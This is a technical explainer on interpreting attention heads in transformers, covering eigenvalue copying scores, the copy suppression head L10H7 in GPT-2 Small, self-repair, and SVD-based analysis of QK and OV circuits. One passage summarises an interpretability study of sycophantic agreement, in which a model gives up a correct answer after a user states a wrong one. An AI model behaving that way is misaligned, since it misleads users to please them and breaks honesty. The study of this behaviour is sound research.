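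Olsson and colleagues used a head's output to measure how much it copies. They ran each head on sequences of 25 random tokens, leaving out the most and least common ones. They converted the output to logits, subtracted the mean and set negative values to zero. They then compared the boost to the attended token with the boosts to all tokens in the sequence, and rescaled the result to run from −1 (the head raises only other tokens) to +1 (it raises only the attended one). In small models without MLPs, this score correlated well with the eigenvalue score.

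The eigenvalue score and the output test could disagree in larger models for several reasons. The output test uses the residual stream after earlier layers have modified it, while the eigenvalue score assumes a fixed vector for each token. The output test also covers only tokens that the head attends to, so if a head always attends to the first token, the result mostly describes one column of its OV circuit. The eigenvalue score counts every vocabulary entry, including rare tokens that barely appeared in training.

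The copying test also had a small flaw. Olsson and colleagues mistakenly left out the start token, which they had put in front of the sequences for their attention test because some heads otherwise got anomalously low scores.

### Choosing the input embedding

For heads after the first layer, W_U W_OV W_E leaves out what earlier layers add to the head's input. Many analyses of GPT-2 Small therefore replace W_E with the output of the first MLP. *Copy Suppression* (2023), a study of one head in layer 10, uses W_U W_OV MLP_0(W_E). The MLP is nonlinear, but it turns each token's embedding into one fixed vector, so the result is still a matrix with one column per token and the eigenvalue method applies.

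The choice can change the score. Suppose an earlier layer swapped the vectors of tokens 0 and 1, and those of tokens 2 and 3, before the toy head read them. Attending to token 0 would then lower token 0 and raise token 1. The eigenvalues would be −2 and −2 instead of 2 and 2, and the score would be −1. Real layers don't do anything this tidy, but the example shows why two papers can get different scores for the same head even if both do the arithmetic correctly.

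Researchers also use this kind of table to look for patterns other than copying. *Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation* (2023) adapts Wang and colleagues' score to detect successor heads, which raise the logit for "Tuesday" when they attend to "Monday". The adapted score starts from the residual stream after the first MLP and checks whether the top five logits include the next item in the sequence. Ferrando and colleagues note that the usual OV table for successor heads also includes the first MLP. If a successor head raised only the next item's logit, every diagonal entry in its table would be zero, so the table's eigenvalues would sum to zero.

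### Copying in later circuit studies

In *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, Adhikari (2025) applied the eigenvalue ratio to a model small enough to inspect completely. The task is a symbolic version of the sentences about Mary and John. The input is two names, then one of them again, then a marker, and the model has to predict the name that appeared only once. The model has one attention layer, no MLPs, and a vocabulary of six names and two special tokens.

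With a single head, the model gave each of the two names a probability of about 0.5. The head's OV circuit copied names well, but its attention was almost uniform, so it copied both. With two heads, the model solved the task perfectly. The first head attended to the first two names, and its OV eigenvalues indicated copying. Half of the second head's OV eigenvalues were real and positive, and the other half were complex with negative real parts. Adhikari interprets this as a mix of copying and subtracting, which fits the finding that the head's output mostly pointed in the direction from the wrong name to the right one.

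Adhikari also reports eigenvalue ratios for the QK circuits. The first head's largest eigenvalues are about −5.2 and the pair 2.3 ± 1.6i. They sum to −0.6 and their magnitudes sum to about 10.8, which gives the reported ratio of −0.06. The second head has an eigenvalue of about −17.5 and a ratio of −0.65, which Adhikari interprets as strong suppression.

The QK figures are harder to interpret than the OV ones. The model makes its only prediction at the marker, and in a one-layer model that prediction depends only on attention from the marker. So the rows of the full QK circuit for the six names have no effect on the answer, but they help determine the eigenvalues. The matrix also leaves out position, which both heads rely on. A model trained without position embeddings was right only about 70% of the time.

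One clear advantage of weight-based scores over experimental circuit searches is that they give the same answer every time. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) used an automated search to find the parts of five Pythia models that carry out literal copying, such as predicting "D" after "A B C D ... A B C". They varied only how common the tokens were in the training data and repeated each search three times, which gave 75 circuits.

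The circuits differed in structure, but the connections found for one frequency band also worked for the others. In the models above 70 million parameters, the part shared by most bands' circuits recovered at least 99% of their performance. A head's absence from one discovered circuit is therefore weak evidence that it doesn't copy.

### Copying concepts instead of tokens

Elhage and colleagues found it hard to define copying precisely. In models slightly larger than those in their paper, they often saw heads that copy some mix of gender, plurality and tense from nearby words. Olsson and colleagues describe an induction head that helps with translation, and point out that literal copying is the special case of translating English into English. Ferrando and colleagues describe the looser pattern as "A* B* ... A" leading to B, where A* and B* are related in meaning to A and B.

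The eigenvalue score treats these cases differently. Imagine a vocabulary made up of many pairs like "cat" and "chat", its French translation:

- A literal copier adds 1 to the attended word. All its eigenvalues are 1 and it scores +1.
- A concept copier adds 1 to both words of the pair. Each pair contributes the eigenvalues 2 and 0, so it also scores +1.
- A translator adds 1 only to the other word. Each pair contributes 1 and −1, so it scores about 0.

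The score therefore can't distinguish a head that copies a word from one that copies its meaning, and it misses a head that always translates. The diagonal entries alone don't separate the first two heads either, but the off-diagonal entries do.

*The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) finds that token copying and concept copying involve different heads, which attend to different places. When Llama-2-7B is about to copy a multi-token word such as "windowpane" ("window", "p", "ane"), its token copiers attend to the token that comes next, while its concept copiers attend to the end of the word. The paper scores each head by how much attention it gives to the last token of such words, weighted by the length of the value vector.

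Concept copiers are a difficult case for W_U W_OV W_E. The column for "ane" contains only what the head would write from that fragment's own embedding. If earlier layers have assembled the meaning of the whole word at that position, the head can move that meaning, but no column of the matrix includes it. Replacing W_E with the output of the first MLP doesn't help, because that output also depends on only one token.

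A low copying score can also be misleading when the test depends on attention. Chen, Ying and colleagues (*Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, 2026) looked for the heads that make a model give up a correct answer after a user states a wrong one. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct they found ten early heads that carry the user's opinion, and they wanted to rule out that these were ordinary induction heads.

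The copying score uses random sequences of 50 tokens, each repeated once. It measures how strongly a head's output raises the correct next token compared with 512 random tokens. A head counted as an induction head if it was in the top 5% on both this score and attention to the right position. Seven of the model's 1,024 heads qualified. None of the ten opinion heads did, and all of them scored near zero on copying.

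This result is weaker evidence about the OV circuit than it appears, because the score is high only if the head attends to a position holding the correct next token. A head with a perfect copying OV circuit that attended elsewhere would also score near zero. An eigenvalue score would have tested the OV circuit separately.

Two other experiments support the conclusion more directly. When the user described the wrong answer without using any of its words, eight of the ten most influential early heads were the same as before. In the second experiment, Chen, Ying and colleagues moved head outputs from one question to an unrelated one. Moving the opinion heads' outputs raised the first question's wrong answer only about a fifth as much as moving those of the later heads that retrieve answers. If opinion heads carried the answer itself, as a token or as a concept, the answer should have transferred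 much better. The researchers conclude that these heads mostly carry a reference to the user's preferred answer, which later layers resolve using the rest of the prompt.

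## Heads that suppress the tokens they attend to

Reversing the sign of the toy head's W_O gives a head that attends to the same tokens but lowers their logits. Its nonzero eigenvalues are both −2, so its eigenvalue score is −1.

Researchers have proposed that trained heads like this could delete information from the residual stream or lower the logit of a token that appeared earlier in the text.

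### Deleting information

Elhage and colleagues found that some heads have a W_OV with large negative eigenvalues and attend mostly to the current position. They suggested that these heads may free up space in the crowded residual stream.

Suppose an earlier layer has written (0, 0, 1, −1) at some position, and the reversed toy head attends from that position to itself with weight 0.5. The head's eigenvalue for this vector is −2, so it adds 0.5 × −2 = −1 times the vector and cancels it. With a weight of 1, it would add −2 times the vector and leave the reverse, (0, 0, −1, 1). Exact deletion therefore requires the eigenvalue times the attention weight to equal −1, though layer normalization changes the exact figure.

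Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023) found a case of deletion in a four-layer model, described in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*. They measured how much of one first-layer head's output remained in the residual stream after each later layer. Nearly all of it remained until the third layer, where six of the eight heads wrote in the opposite direction and together removed about 91% of it in the median case. When the researchers subtracted the first head's output from what these six heads read through W_V, 91% of that output remained after the third layer's heads had run, compared with 12% normally. The deletion therefore depends on what those heads' OV circuits read.

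Multiplying a head's output by W_U can give a misleading measure of the head's effect when later heads delete that output. By this measure, the first-layer head favored "bottom" over "top" after "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the". But it appeared to favor "bottom" just as strongly when Janiak and colleagues ran it on unrelated text. The apparent preference came from the direction the head happens to write in, and the later heads mostly cancel it.

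### Lowering a token the model is about to repeat

The best-studied suppression head is L10H7 in GPT-2 Small (layer 10, head 7, both counted from 0). *Copy Suppression* analyzes it across ordinary web text. In the unfinished phrase "All's fair in love and", earlier layers push the model toward repeating "love". L10H7 attends from "and" back to "love" and lowers the logit of "love", which makes "war" more likely. If these were the only two possible words, with logits of 5 for "love" and 4 for "war", "war" would have a probability of 0.27. Lowering the logit of "love" by 2 would raise that to 0.73.

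The head writes to the residual stream at "and", where it counteracts a prediction that other parts of the model have made. It doesn't change the residual stream at "love".

Earlier work had found such heads on narrow tasks, where they seemed to work against the right answer. In the sentences about Mary and John, Wang and colleagues found that three heads they called name movers copy "Mary" to the end of the sentence. L10H7 and another head, L11H10, lower the logit of "Mary", so they called these two negative name movers. Olsson and colleagues found heads that do the reverse of induction, lowering the logit of B after "A B ... A".

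Copy suppression accounts for both findings. Once the name movers have predicted "Mary", or induction heads have predicted B, L10H7 attends to the earlier occurrence of the predicted token and lowers that token's logit. In the induction case, it doesn't have to find the earlier A itself. Of all the heads in GPT-2 Small, L10H7 scored highest both for suppressing names and for reversed induction on random tokens.

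To see whether this was typical, the researchers looked at the 5% of predictions where removing the head's effect hurt the model most. These accounted for half of the head's total benefit. In a sample of them, 80% met three conditions:

- A token from the text was among the ten most likely predictions before L10H7 ran.
- That token was one of the two that L10H7 attended to most.
- It was also among the ten tokens whose logits L10H7 lowered most.

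### Reading the OV circuit of L10H7

These observations come from running the model, but the two circuits can also be checked against the weights. The OV matrix is W_U W_OV MLP_0(W_E), which uses the first MLP's output in place of the token embedding. GPT-2 uses the same matrix to embed and unembed tokens, and earlier studies had found that its later layers often rely more on the first MLP's output than on the original embedding. *Copy Suppression* supports this choice by showing that subtracting W_E from the residual stream just after the first MLP slightly lowered the model's average loss, from 3.047 to 3.044. Later layers can evidently do without the original embedding.

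If L10H7 suppresses whatever token it attends to, the diagonal entry in each column should be among the most negative. It is one of the ten most negative of about 50,000 entries for 84.70% of the vocabulary, and in the bottom 5% for 98.86%. In a random matrix, the diagonal entry would be in the bottom ten for about 0.02% of tokens. Ranking within a column is also unaffected by adding a constant to every logit, unlike the eigenvalue score.

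The head's behavior on web text also matches this reading. In 78.24% of the cases where L10H7 gave a source token more than 10% of its attention, that token was among the ten whose logits the head's output lowered most.

Many of the exceptions are function words such as "of", "the" and "in". The head also suppresses variants of the attended token. In 42% of the high-attention cases, the attended token was in the bottom ten but another token was lowest, and that token was nearly always a variant of the attended one, such as "prison" for "prisons". The diagonal alone therefore understates how broadly the head suppresses tokens.

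### Reading the QK circuit of L10H7

For the QK circuit, *Copy Suppression* uses a predicted token's row of W_U as the input to the query, since a residual stream vector that predicts "love" has a large dot product with the row for "love". The input to the key is again the output of the first MLP for a single token. The resulting matrix, W_U W_QK MLP_0(W_E), has a row for every predicted token and a column for every source token. The diagonal entry is the largest in 95.72% of the rows. So, at least with these idealized inputs, L10H7 usually gives its highest score to an earlier occurrence of the token the model is about to predict.

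The large diagonal could have a simpler explanation, which needs to be ruled out. GPT-2 shares its embedding and unembedding matrices, so the row of W_U for "love" is also the embedding of "love". The head could therefore just be looking for earlier copies of the current token, whatever the model is predicting. In the phrase above, such a head would look for another "and" instead of "love".

The researchers tested this by also using the first MLP's output on the query side, because later layers mostly represent the current token this way. If L10H7 were matching the current token, the diagonal entries should have stayed at the top of their rows, but they ranked much lower. L3H0, a head that does match repeated tokens, showed the opposite pattern. The control is convincing evidence that L10H7's queries respond to predictions, but it is a weak test of how well single-token vectors represent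 real queries and keys.

### Testing how much the two readings explain

A head can pass both tests on the weights and still spend most of its time doing something else. *Copy Suppression* therefore removes everything from L10H7's output except the two mechanisms and measures how closely the model's predictions match the original ones. The procedure, which the paper calls copy suppression-preserving ablation, works like this at each destination:

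1. Split the head's output into one vector for each source, already multiplied by its attention weight.
2. For the OV restriction, keep only the part of each vector that lies along the source token's own row of W_U, and only if it lowers that token's logit.
3. For the QK restriction, keep only the vectors from the 5% of source tokens that the model currently considers most likely to come next. Replace the others with their average over many texts.
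4. Pass the result directly to the logits and compare the new predictions with the original ones.

The comparison uses the KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero when they are identical. The baseline replaces the head's whole direct contribution to the logits with its average. The share of the effect explained is then:

```
effect explained = 1 - (KL after keeping only the mechanism) / (KL after replacing everything)
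```

If replacing everything gave an average KL of 0.0100 and keeping only the mechanism gave 0.0023, the share would be 77%. "Explained" here means the mechanism alone nearly reproduces the model's output probabilities. The measure covers only the head's direct effect, which accounts for most of its effect on loss.

| What remains of the head | Effect explained |
| --- | --- |
| QK restriction only | 95.2% |
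| OV restriction only | 81.1% |
| Both restrictions | 76.9% |
| Attention recomputed from the prediction of each source token alone | 25% |
| The same, with related words and two fitted numbers per token | 61% |

The OV restriction removes far more of the head's effect than the QK restriction, likely because the OV restriction keeps only the attended token's own direction and so discards some of the suppression of related words.

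The QK restriction behind the 95.2% figure drops unlikely tokens but keeps the real model's attention weights for the rest, so it doesn't test whether the head's learned weights predict attention. The last two rows of the table come from a stricter experiment that leaves the OV side alone and recomputes attention using only how strongly the residual stream predicts each source token. This recovered 25%, which rose to 61% after the researchers included related words and fitted a scale and an offset for each vocabulary token. Part of the query lies outside the predicted tokens' directions, and the researchers don't know what that part represents.

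The mechanism explains 82% of the effect when measured by the average change in the model's loss, but only 45% when measured by the absolute change on each prediction, partly because L10H7 has many small effects. L10H7 also makes predictions worse almost as often as it makes them better. Some other heads in the last three layers scored above 50% under the same restrictions, though none as high as L10H7. Its score of 76.9% is therefore less impressive than it would be if unrelated heads scored near zero.

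The paper also doesn't explain when the head suppresses or by how much. Still, it is a rare account of one head's main job on ordinary text, derived from both circuits and tested on the model's output. It dates from 2023 and covers a small model from 2019. In GPT-2 Medium, the same QK test picked out two heads, both among the three that pushed hardest against the right name in the Mary and John sentences. The Pythia models, which use separate embedding and unembedding matrices, have weaker versions of these heads.

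### Self-repair

Copy suppression complicates a common experiment, in which researchers disable a head and measure how much worse the model performs. Suppose a name mover raises the logit of "Mary" by 3, and L10H7 then lowers it by 1. Disabling the name mover removes the 3, but L10H7 then has no prediction to suppress and stops subtracting 1. The logit falls by only 2, so the experiment understates the name mover's contribution. Researchers call this kind of compensation self-repair.

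*Copy Suppression* measures this compensation by disabling all three name movers in GPT-2 Small and recording how much each later head changes its contribution to the right answer. L10H7 and L11H10 account for 39% of it. When the researchers replaced what these two heads read from the name movers, the heads no longer attended more to "Mary" than to "John", as the account predicts. Much of the remaining compensation comes from backup heads, which instead attend less to a name that the name movers have already copied, and start copying it when the name movers are disabled.

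The two suppression heads also compensate for each other. L11H10 suppresses a token less if L10H7 has already lowered its logit, so disabling L10H7 makes L11H10 suppress more. A search that disables one head at a time can therefore underestimate the importance of both.

On ordinary text, suppression explains only part of the compensation that follows when a head is disabled. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, disabled single heads in several model families and found partial compensation in many later layers. The amount varied widely from one token to the next and sometimes exceeded the head's original effect. Possibly 30% of the compensation came from the last layer normalization. A head's output often points the same way as the rest of the residual stream, so removing it shortens the vector. Layer normalization then divides by a smaller number,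 which enlarges every remaining contribution. This rescaling happens even for heads in the last layer of Pythia models, where no later head or MLP can compensate.

### Facts that contradict the prompt

*Competition of Mechanisms* (2024) found that L10H7 and L11H10 also affect whether GPT-2 Small answers from the prompt or from its own knowledge. Given a prompt such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by", the model usually answers "Google". The two heads attend to "Google" and lower its logit, and they account for about 70% of the attention heads' total contribution against that answer. Multiplying their attention to "Google" by 5 raised the share of correct answers from about 4% to 50%.

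These heads lower the copied token whether it is true or false, as copy suppression predicts, rather than favoring true statements. Campregher, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* by putting the true answer in the prompt. If the heads suppressed only false statements, strengthening their attention should have made little difference. But GPT-2 Small gave the correct answer less than 90% of the time with the attention multiplied by 5, and less than 70% with it multiplied by 10.

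Another reason for the correct answers in the original experiment is that the prompt often contains them. In 62% of the prompts, the subject includes the answer, as in "Nintendo DS Lite". With the attention multiplied by 10, GPT-2 Small answered correctly on 71% of these prompts and on only 23% of the others. Suppressing the false answer often just leaves another word from the prompt as the best remaining candidate.

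*Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024), a separate study of GPT-2, finds that the same two heads lower the logit of a country named in the prompt. Blocking them weakened the suppression in layer 10, but it remained strong in layer 11, so other parts of the model must also contribute.

### Suppression in other models

There is little evidence from larger and newer models. Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, repeated the iPhone experiment on Llama 3.1 8B, a 2024 model. Strengthening the two heads that most favored the facts raised the share of correct answers only from 15% to 22%. The model may spread suppression over many heads, or finding heads by their direct effect on the logits may not work on this model. The experiment doesn't show which explanation is right.

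Averages can also hide a head's role. Campregher and colleagues found a head in Pythia-6.9B that favored copying when the answer was a place and opposed it when the answer was a language. Its average effect over all prompts was close to zero, so a search based on averages would have missed it.

Some tasks require suppression. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) studies a model trained on a number puzzle with the rows, columns and boxes of sudoku. Some of its heads specialize in one region of the grid. They attend to the digits already placed there and lower their logits, since those digits are no longer legal moves. The OV circuit of such a head resembles that of L10H7, but its QK circuit selects tokens by their region of the grid rather than by whether the model is predicting them.

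### Why suppression heads form

*Copy Suppression* suggests several reasons training might produce a head that lowers likely tokens. The head may correct earlier heads that copy too readily. It may also keep the model from being too confident, since a confident wrong prediction incurs a high loss. Removing L10H7's direct effect turned GPT-2 Small from slightly overconfident to slightly underconfident, but the head's influence on confidence could be a side effect. The paper suggests looking at when suppression heads appear during training.

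Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, did this for Pythia models on the Mary and John sentences. Early in training, these models go through a phase where they usually prefer "John", the wrong name. In the 160-million-parameter model, accuracy at choosing between the two names fell to 32% before recovering. At that point, a group of heads was already copying the repeated name. The head that suppresses "John" in the finished model put less than 1% of its attention on that name, but this rose to 85% a thousand training steps later.

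Dahiya and Blondin then copied that head's four weight matrices from the finished model into the early one. The average logit difference between the right and wrong names rose from −0.75 to +0.85, 35% of the way to its final value. In the 410-million and 1-billion-parameter models, the same copying moved the difference 68% and 41% of the way.

Copying appeared before suppression, as we would expect if suppression heads form to correct copying. But Dahiya and Blondin point out that the training data could also produce this order, and that settling the question would require intervening during training. They also chose the head for its effect on these sentences, so it may not do the same job as L10H7 on ordinary text.

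Small models trained to sort lists complicate the correction theory. In *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025), a copying head and a suppressing head with similar QK circuits work in parallel. The suppressing head doesn't receive the copying head's output, so it can't be correcting mistakes in it. The paper concludes that the suppressing head adjusts how confident the copying head's predictions are.

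## Splitting the circuits along singular directions

All four eigenvalues of the toy head's W_QK are 0, although the matrix makes token 0 attend to token 2 and token 1 attend to token 3. Eigenvectors can't describe a head that matches one direction with a different one, but the SVD can, because each of its pieces has separate input and output directions. Applying the SVD to W_QK and W_OV lets us examine a head one piece at a time.

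### What one piece does

Each circuit is a sum of at most d_head pieces. Leaving out the division by the square root of d_head, the sums are:

```
W_QK = sum of s_n q_n k_n^T        W_OV = sum of t_n o_n v_n^T

score_ij        = sum of s_n (q_n · x_i) (k_n · x_j)
W_OV x_j        = sum of t_n (v_n · x_j) o_n
```

Here s_n and t_n are singular values, and the vectors q_n, k_n, o_n and v_n all have length 1.

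A piece of W_QK pairs one query direction, q_n, with one key direction, k_n. It changes the attention score only if the destination vector has a component along q_n and the source vector has one along k_n. A piece of W_OV writes a vector along o_n in proportion to the source vector's component along v_n.

The toy head's W_QK has two pieces, each with singular value 3. One matches token 0 at the destination with token 2 at the source, and the other matches token 1 with token 3. Its W_OV has two pieces, each with singular value 2. One reads the difference between coordinates 0 and 1 and writes back along the same direction, and the other does this for coordinates 2 and 3.

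Reversing the signs of both vectors in a piece leaves the piece unchanged. Components of −2 along q_n and −1 along k_n therefore add as much to the score as components of 2 and 1, so both the positive and negative sides of a direction can be meaningful.

The pieces depend only on the products W_QK and W_OV, so inserting a matrix M or N inside the head doesn't affect them. But they also depend on lengths and angles in the residual stream. Without layer normalization, you can stretch the stream along some direction and adjust every matrix to compensate. This keeps W_OV's eigenvalues but generally changes its singular values.

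The pieces of W_QK and W_OV are also numbered independently. If piece 2 of W_QK causes the head to attend to a source, the head moves what all the pieces of W_OV read there, not just what piece 2 of W_OV reads.

### Reading OV pieces as lists of tokens

In 2022, Millidge and Black proposed the most direct way to interpret an OV piece, which is to multiply the direction it writes, o_n, by W_U and list the tokens with the largest results. In GPT-2 Medium, many of these lists have an obvious theme. One head in layer 22 has a piece with words about fire at one end and words about ice at the other. A head's first piece often gives only very common tokens. Random matrices give lists with no theme.

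A theme is easier to trust if it matches something measured separately. Campregher and colleagues made this comparison in Pythia-6.9B, where they had already measured how strongly each head affected answers about places, languages and organizations. The results were mixed:

| Head | Effect on answers | Themes in its token lists |
| --- | --- | --- |
| L20H18 | favors the true answer, except for organizations | places and languages |
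| L21H7 | favors the true answer for organizations | food, clothing and hobbies |
| L15H17 | favors the copied false answer in general | mostly grammatical tokens |
| L24H5 | favors the false answer for places and the true one for languages | places, nearly all in English-speaking Commonwealth countries |

The lists for L20H18 fit its behavior well. L21H7's lists have a clear theme, but not the expected one, and you couldn't guess from L24H5's lists that it pushes in opposite directions for places and languages. It is also easy to read too much into a list. Campregher and colleagues described part of another head's lists as organic and inorganic materials, with "aluminum", "algae" and "almond" as examples, but all three words also begin with "al".

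The matrix convention matters here too, because a head may read about one topic, such as fire, and write about another. Campregher and colleagues unembed the V of W_O W_V = USV, which holds the directions that the head reads if vectors are columns and the directions it writes if they are rows.

### Relations other than copying

The two directions in an OV piece also show what the eigenvalue copying score leaves out. The sum of W_OV's eigenvalues is:

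```
sum of eigenvalues = sum of t_n (o_n · v_n)
```

A piece adds to the sum if it writes roughly along its read direction, subtracts if it writes roughly the opposite way, and contributes nothing if it writes at a right angle, however strong it is. The same rule holds for the full OV circuit, where the directions are mixes of tokens.

Suppose a head's full OV circuit raises the logit of "Tuesday" by 4 when the head attends to "Monday", "Wednesday" by 3 when it attends to "Tuesday", and "Thursday" by 2 when it attends to "Wednesday", and has no other effect. All the eigenvalues are 0, so the copying score is undefined. The SVD gives three pieces, with singular values 4, 3 and 2, and each piece reads one day and writes the next.

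The SVD can also be hard to interpret if the head maps each day to the next equally strongly, with "Sunday" leading back to "Monday". All seven singular values are then the same, so any seven perpendicular mixes of days can serve as the read directions, and the lists might look like noise even though the head follows a simple rule. The eigenvalues are seven evenly spaced points on a circle around 0, so the copying score is 0.

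Testing for a particular relation avoids both problems. We can write down pairs such as "Monday" and "Tuesday" or "one" and "two", and count how often the second token is among the highest entries in the first token's column of the full OV circuit. The tests for name copying and for successor heads, which Gould and colleagues described in 2023, both work this way. Elhelo and Geva generalize this approach, inferring a head's function from its parameters by checking which listed relations it implements. These tests can find only relations that someone has thought to list. The SVD doesn't require a list, but someone has to work out what its pieces mean.

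### A signal between two heads

A head can also write a signal that only later heads use, and that signal may not show up in any list of tokens. In GPT-2 Small, Wang and colleagues found four such heads: L7H3, L7H9, L8H6 and L8H10. In the sentences about Mary and John, these inhibition heads make a name mover, L9H9, attend less to "John", which leaves "Mary" as the name to copy.

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024), in *Talking Heads*, looked for this connection in the weights. They first tried Elhage and colleagues' composition score, but heads known to work together didn't reliably score higher than random heads.

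The SVD suggests why. For an earlier head that affects a later head's queries, the score breaks up like this:

```
c_n      = ||o_n^T W_QK|| / ||W_QK||_F

score^2  = sum of t_n^2 c_n^2 / sum of t_n^2
```

Here c_n is the composition score of a single piece of the earlier head's W_OV, and the whole head's score is a kind of average over all 64 pieces. This average can hide a strong channel that uses one direction. If the t_n are equal, and one piece scores 0.5 while the other 63 score 0.1, the whole head's score is only about 0.12.

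Merullo and colleagues therefore scored each piece separately. For the connection from L8H6 to L9H9, piece 2 of L8H6 (counting from 0) scored 5 standard deviations above that head's average. The other inhibition heads also had a single dominant piece. L3H0, which detects repeated tokens, connected to the inhibition heads mainly through its pieces 1 and 2. But with this method they found no comparable channel between an induction head's keys and the earlier head that supplies them.

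A high c_n doesn't by itself show that a piece matters. The formula for c_n leaves out t_n, so a piece that passes on almost nothing can still score highly. Merullo and colleagues tested this by setting one singular value to zero and measuring how much more attention L9H9 gave to "Mary" than to the first "John". Removing a head's highest-scoring piece generally reduced this difference by 7% to 14%, which is fairly large for deleting one of 64 pieces in one of four heads that do similar work. Removing the one in L7H3 had little effect.

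A second experiment showed what one of these signals means. Merullo and colleagues replaced the output of L8H10 with a multiple of the direction that its piece 1 writes. Depending on the sign of the multiple, L9H9 avoided either the first or the second name in the sentence. This worked for 200 sentences, half with each order of names. The inserted vector came from the weights and contained nothing about the names themselves, so the signal must refer to a name by its position. Random heads and other pieces did not have this effect.

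The same mechanism helps explain why GPT-2 Small struggles to recall items from long lists. Merullo and colleagues found a three-dimensional subspace that distinguishes the items and becomes crowded as the list grows. Interventions based on this finding often raised accuracy on their list task by over 20%.

*Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* also criticizes the composition score, but for emphasizing directions with large singular values. It instead measures the overlap between the whole subspace that one head writes to and the one that another reads from, ignoring singular values. This overlap ranges from 0 for perpendicular subspaces to 64 for identical ones. In GPT-2 Small, the strongest links include those from L8H10 to three heads that copy names and from L4H11 and L5H6 to induction heads, which fit earlier experimental findings. Of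 the 20 strongest links to value inputs, though, only one joined two heads of known function.

The two measures have rank correlations of 0.84 to 0.89 across all pairs of heads, but only −0.25 to 0.19 among pairs in the top 3% of either measure. Selection causes some of that drop, because a pair that is high on one measure is included whatever its value on the other. Neither approach replaces the other. A measure of whole subspaces is better suited to heads that share many directions, because one shared direction can add at most 1 to an overlap that would be about 5 for two random subspaces.

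### Which pieces produce a particular score

A composition score is the same for every text. Franco and Crovella (2024), in *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, instead used the SVD to split individual attention scores, because they found that which pieces matter depends on the text. They studied GPT-2 Small on 256 sentences like the one about Mary and John. GPT-2 adds constants to its queries and keys, which they included by appending a 1 to every residual stream vector. The extended QK matrix still has rank at most 64.

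Each score is then a sum of up to 64 terms, some positive and some negative. To find the important ones, Franco and Crovella set aside the largest group of terms whose sum is zero or less. Suppose the terms are 6, 2, 1, 0.5, −1 and −2, for a score of 6.5. The last four add up to −1.5, and including the 2 would make the sum positive, so the method keeps 6 and 2. In GPT-2 Small it usually kept 20 terms or fewer, and often only 2 or 3.

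They considered only cases where a head put more than half of its attention on one source, and left out attention to the first token. Once they had the important directions, they could measure how much each earlier head had written along them and trace a signal back through the model from a single run.

The rule can leave a handful of terms even when the singular directions have no structure, so a small count is weaker evidence of structure than it seems. Suppose 64 terms are drawn at random from a distribution with mean zero and happen to have a positive sum. By a rough calculation, the four largest usually come close to that sum or exceed it, because the remaining terms mostly cancel.

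*Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (Franco, Loughridge and Crovella, 2026) provides a better test. It subtracts the average score of the other sources from the score of the attended one, because softmax depends only on differences between scores. It then measures how evenly the terms contribute by dividing the square of their average absolute value by the average of their squares. This ratio is 1 if all the terms have the same size and 1/64 if only one of 64 is nonzero. Random terms from a normal distribution give about 0.64.

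In Pythia-160M, the ratio fell during training for the heads that handle the Mary and John sentences. The fall disappeared when the researchers randomly rotated the singular vectors but kept the singular values, so the concentration depends on the particular directions, and a few large singular values can't explain it. By the end of training, one to four pieces typically accounted for the attention to a source.

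Some of the largest contributions came from pieces with the smallest singular values. This agrees with the compression results, where ranking directions by singular value alone worked badly. *Small Singular Values Matter* finds a related pattern in the weight matrices of trained transformers. Both the largest and the smallest singular values differ from those of random matrices, and their directions overlap considerably with the directions in which the model's activations vary most. An analyst who looks only at a head's pieces with the largest singular values could therefore miss important ones.

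### From scores to circuits for single prompts

Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) automated this kind of analysis in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*. Each time a head attends to a source, they consider every combination of an earlier component and a singular direction. They rank these combinations by their effect on the attention weight after softmax, then remove the top ones until the weight falls below a threshold. The removed combinations are the signals that caused the attention, and repeating the procedure for the components that sent them produces a circuit for one prompt.

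In models with RoPE, a head seems to need a different SVD for each distance between tokens. Applying the rotation to the residual stream vectors, instead of to the queries and keys, avoids this. If W_Q has full rank, there is always some vector whose ordinary query equals the original vector's rotated query, and the same is true for keys and W_K. Each head then needs only one W_QK, and so only one SVD.

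An earlier version of the method chose components and directions separately and used a linear approximation to softmax. The new version finds much smaller circuits for the Mary and John sentences:

| Model | Connections, earlier method | Connections, new method | Signals judged interpretable |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 Small | 639 | 154 | 63% |
| Pythia-160M | 354 | 147 | 50% |
| Gemma-2 2B | 7,086 | 215 | 31% |

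Most signals used a single singular direction. To test whether a signal was interpretable, one language model described it from the texts where it was strongest, and a judge model had to accept the description more often for those texts than for random ones. This is an easy test to pass, because a vague description only has to do a little better than chance. The share of signals that passed was also lowest in the largest model. The descriptions had a median accuracy of 0.60 to 0.70 for the three models, compared with 0.76 for descriptions of features from sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to split activations into many separate features.

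Tracing circuits one prompt at a time revealed differences that averaging over prompts would hide. GPT-2 Small used clearly different circuits depending on the order of the two names, while Pythia-160M was more sensitive to small changes in wording. Franco, Rohr and colleagues also tried the task in four languages and found that the same heads took part, but the signals between them were often specific to one language.

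### Labeling every head automatically

Cho, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels*, labeled directions without first choosing a task. They took the top three q, k and v directions of each of the 512 heads in Llama 3.2-1B and had a language model describe the text that activates each direction. They treated a head as a channel that opens when a destination and a source match one of the head's QK pieces and the source also has a component along the head's v directions.

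Head 25 in layer 11 is their most detailed example. For its second QK piece, the query-side label is about festivals and the key-side label is about months, holidays and seasonal events. Its top v directions have labels about Christmas and Halloween. When "pumpkin" follows "Halloween", the head attends from "pumpkin" to "Halloween". Setting the singular value of the second QK piece to zero disrupted this attention, as expected from the labels. The first QK piece has labels about phrases such as "from" followed by a place, and about place abbreviations.

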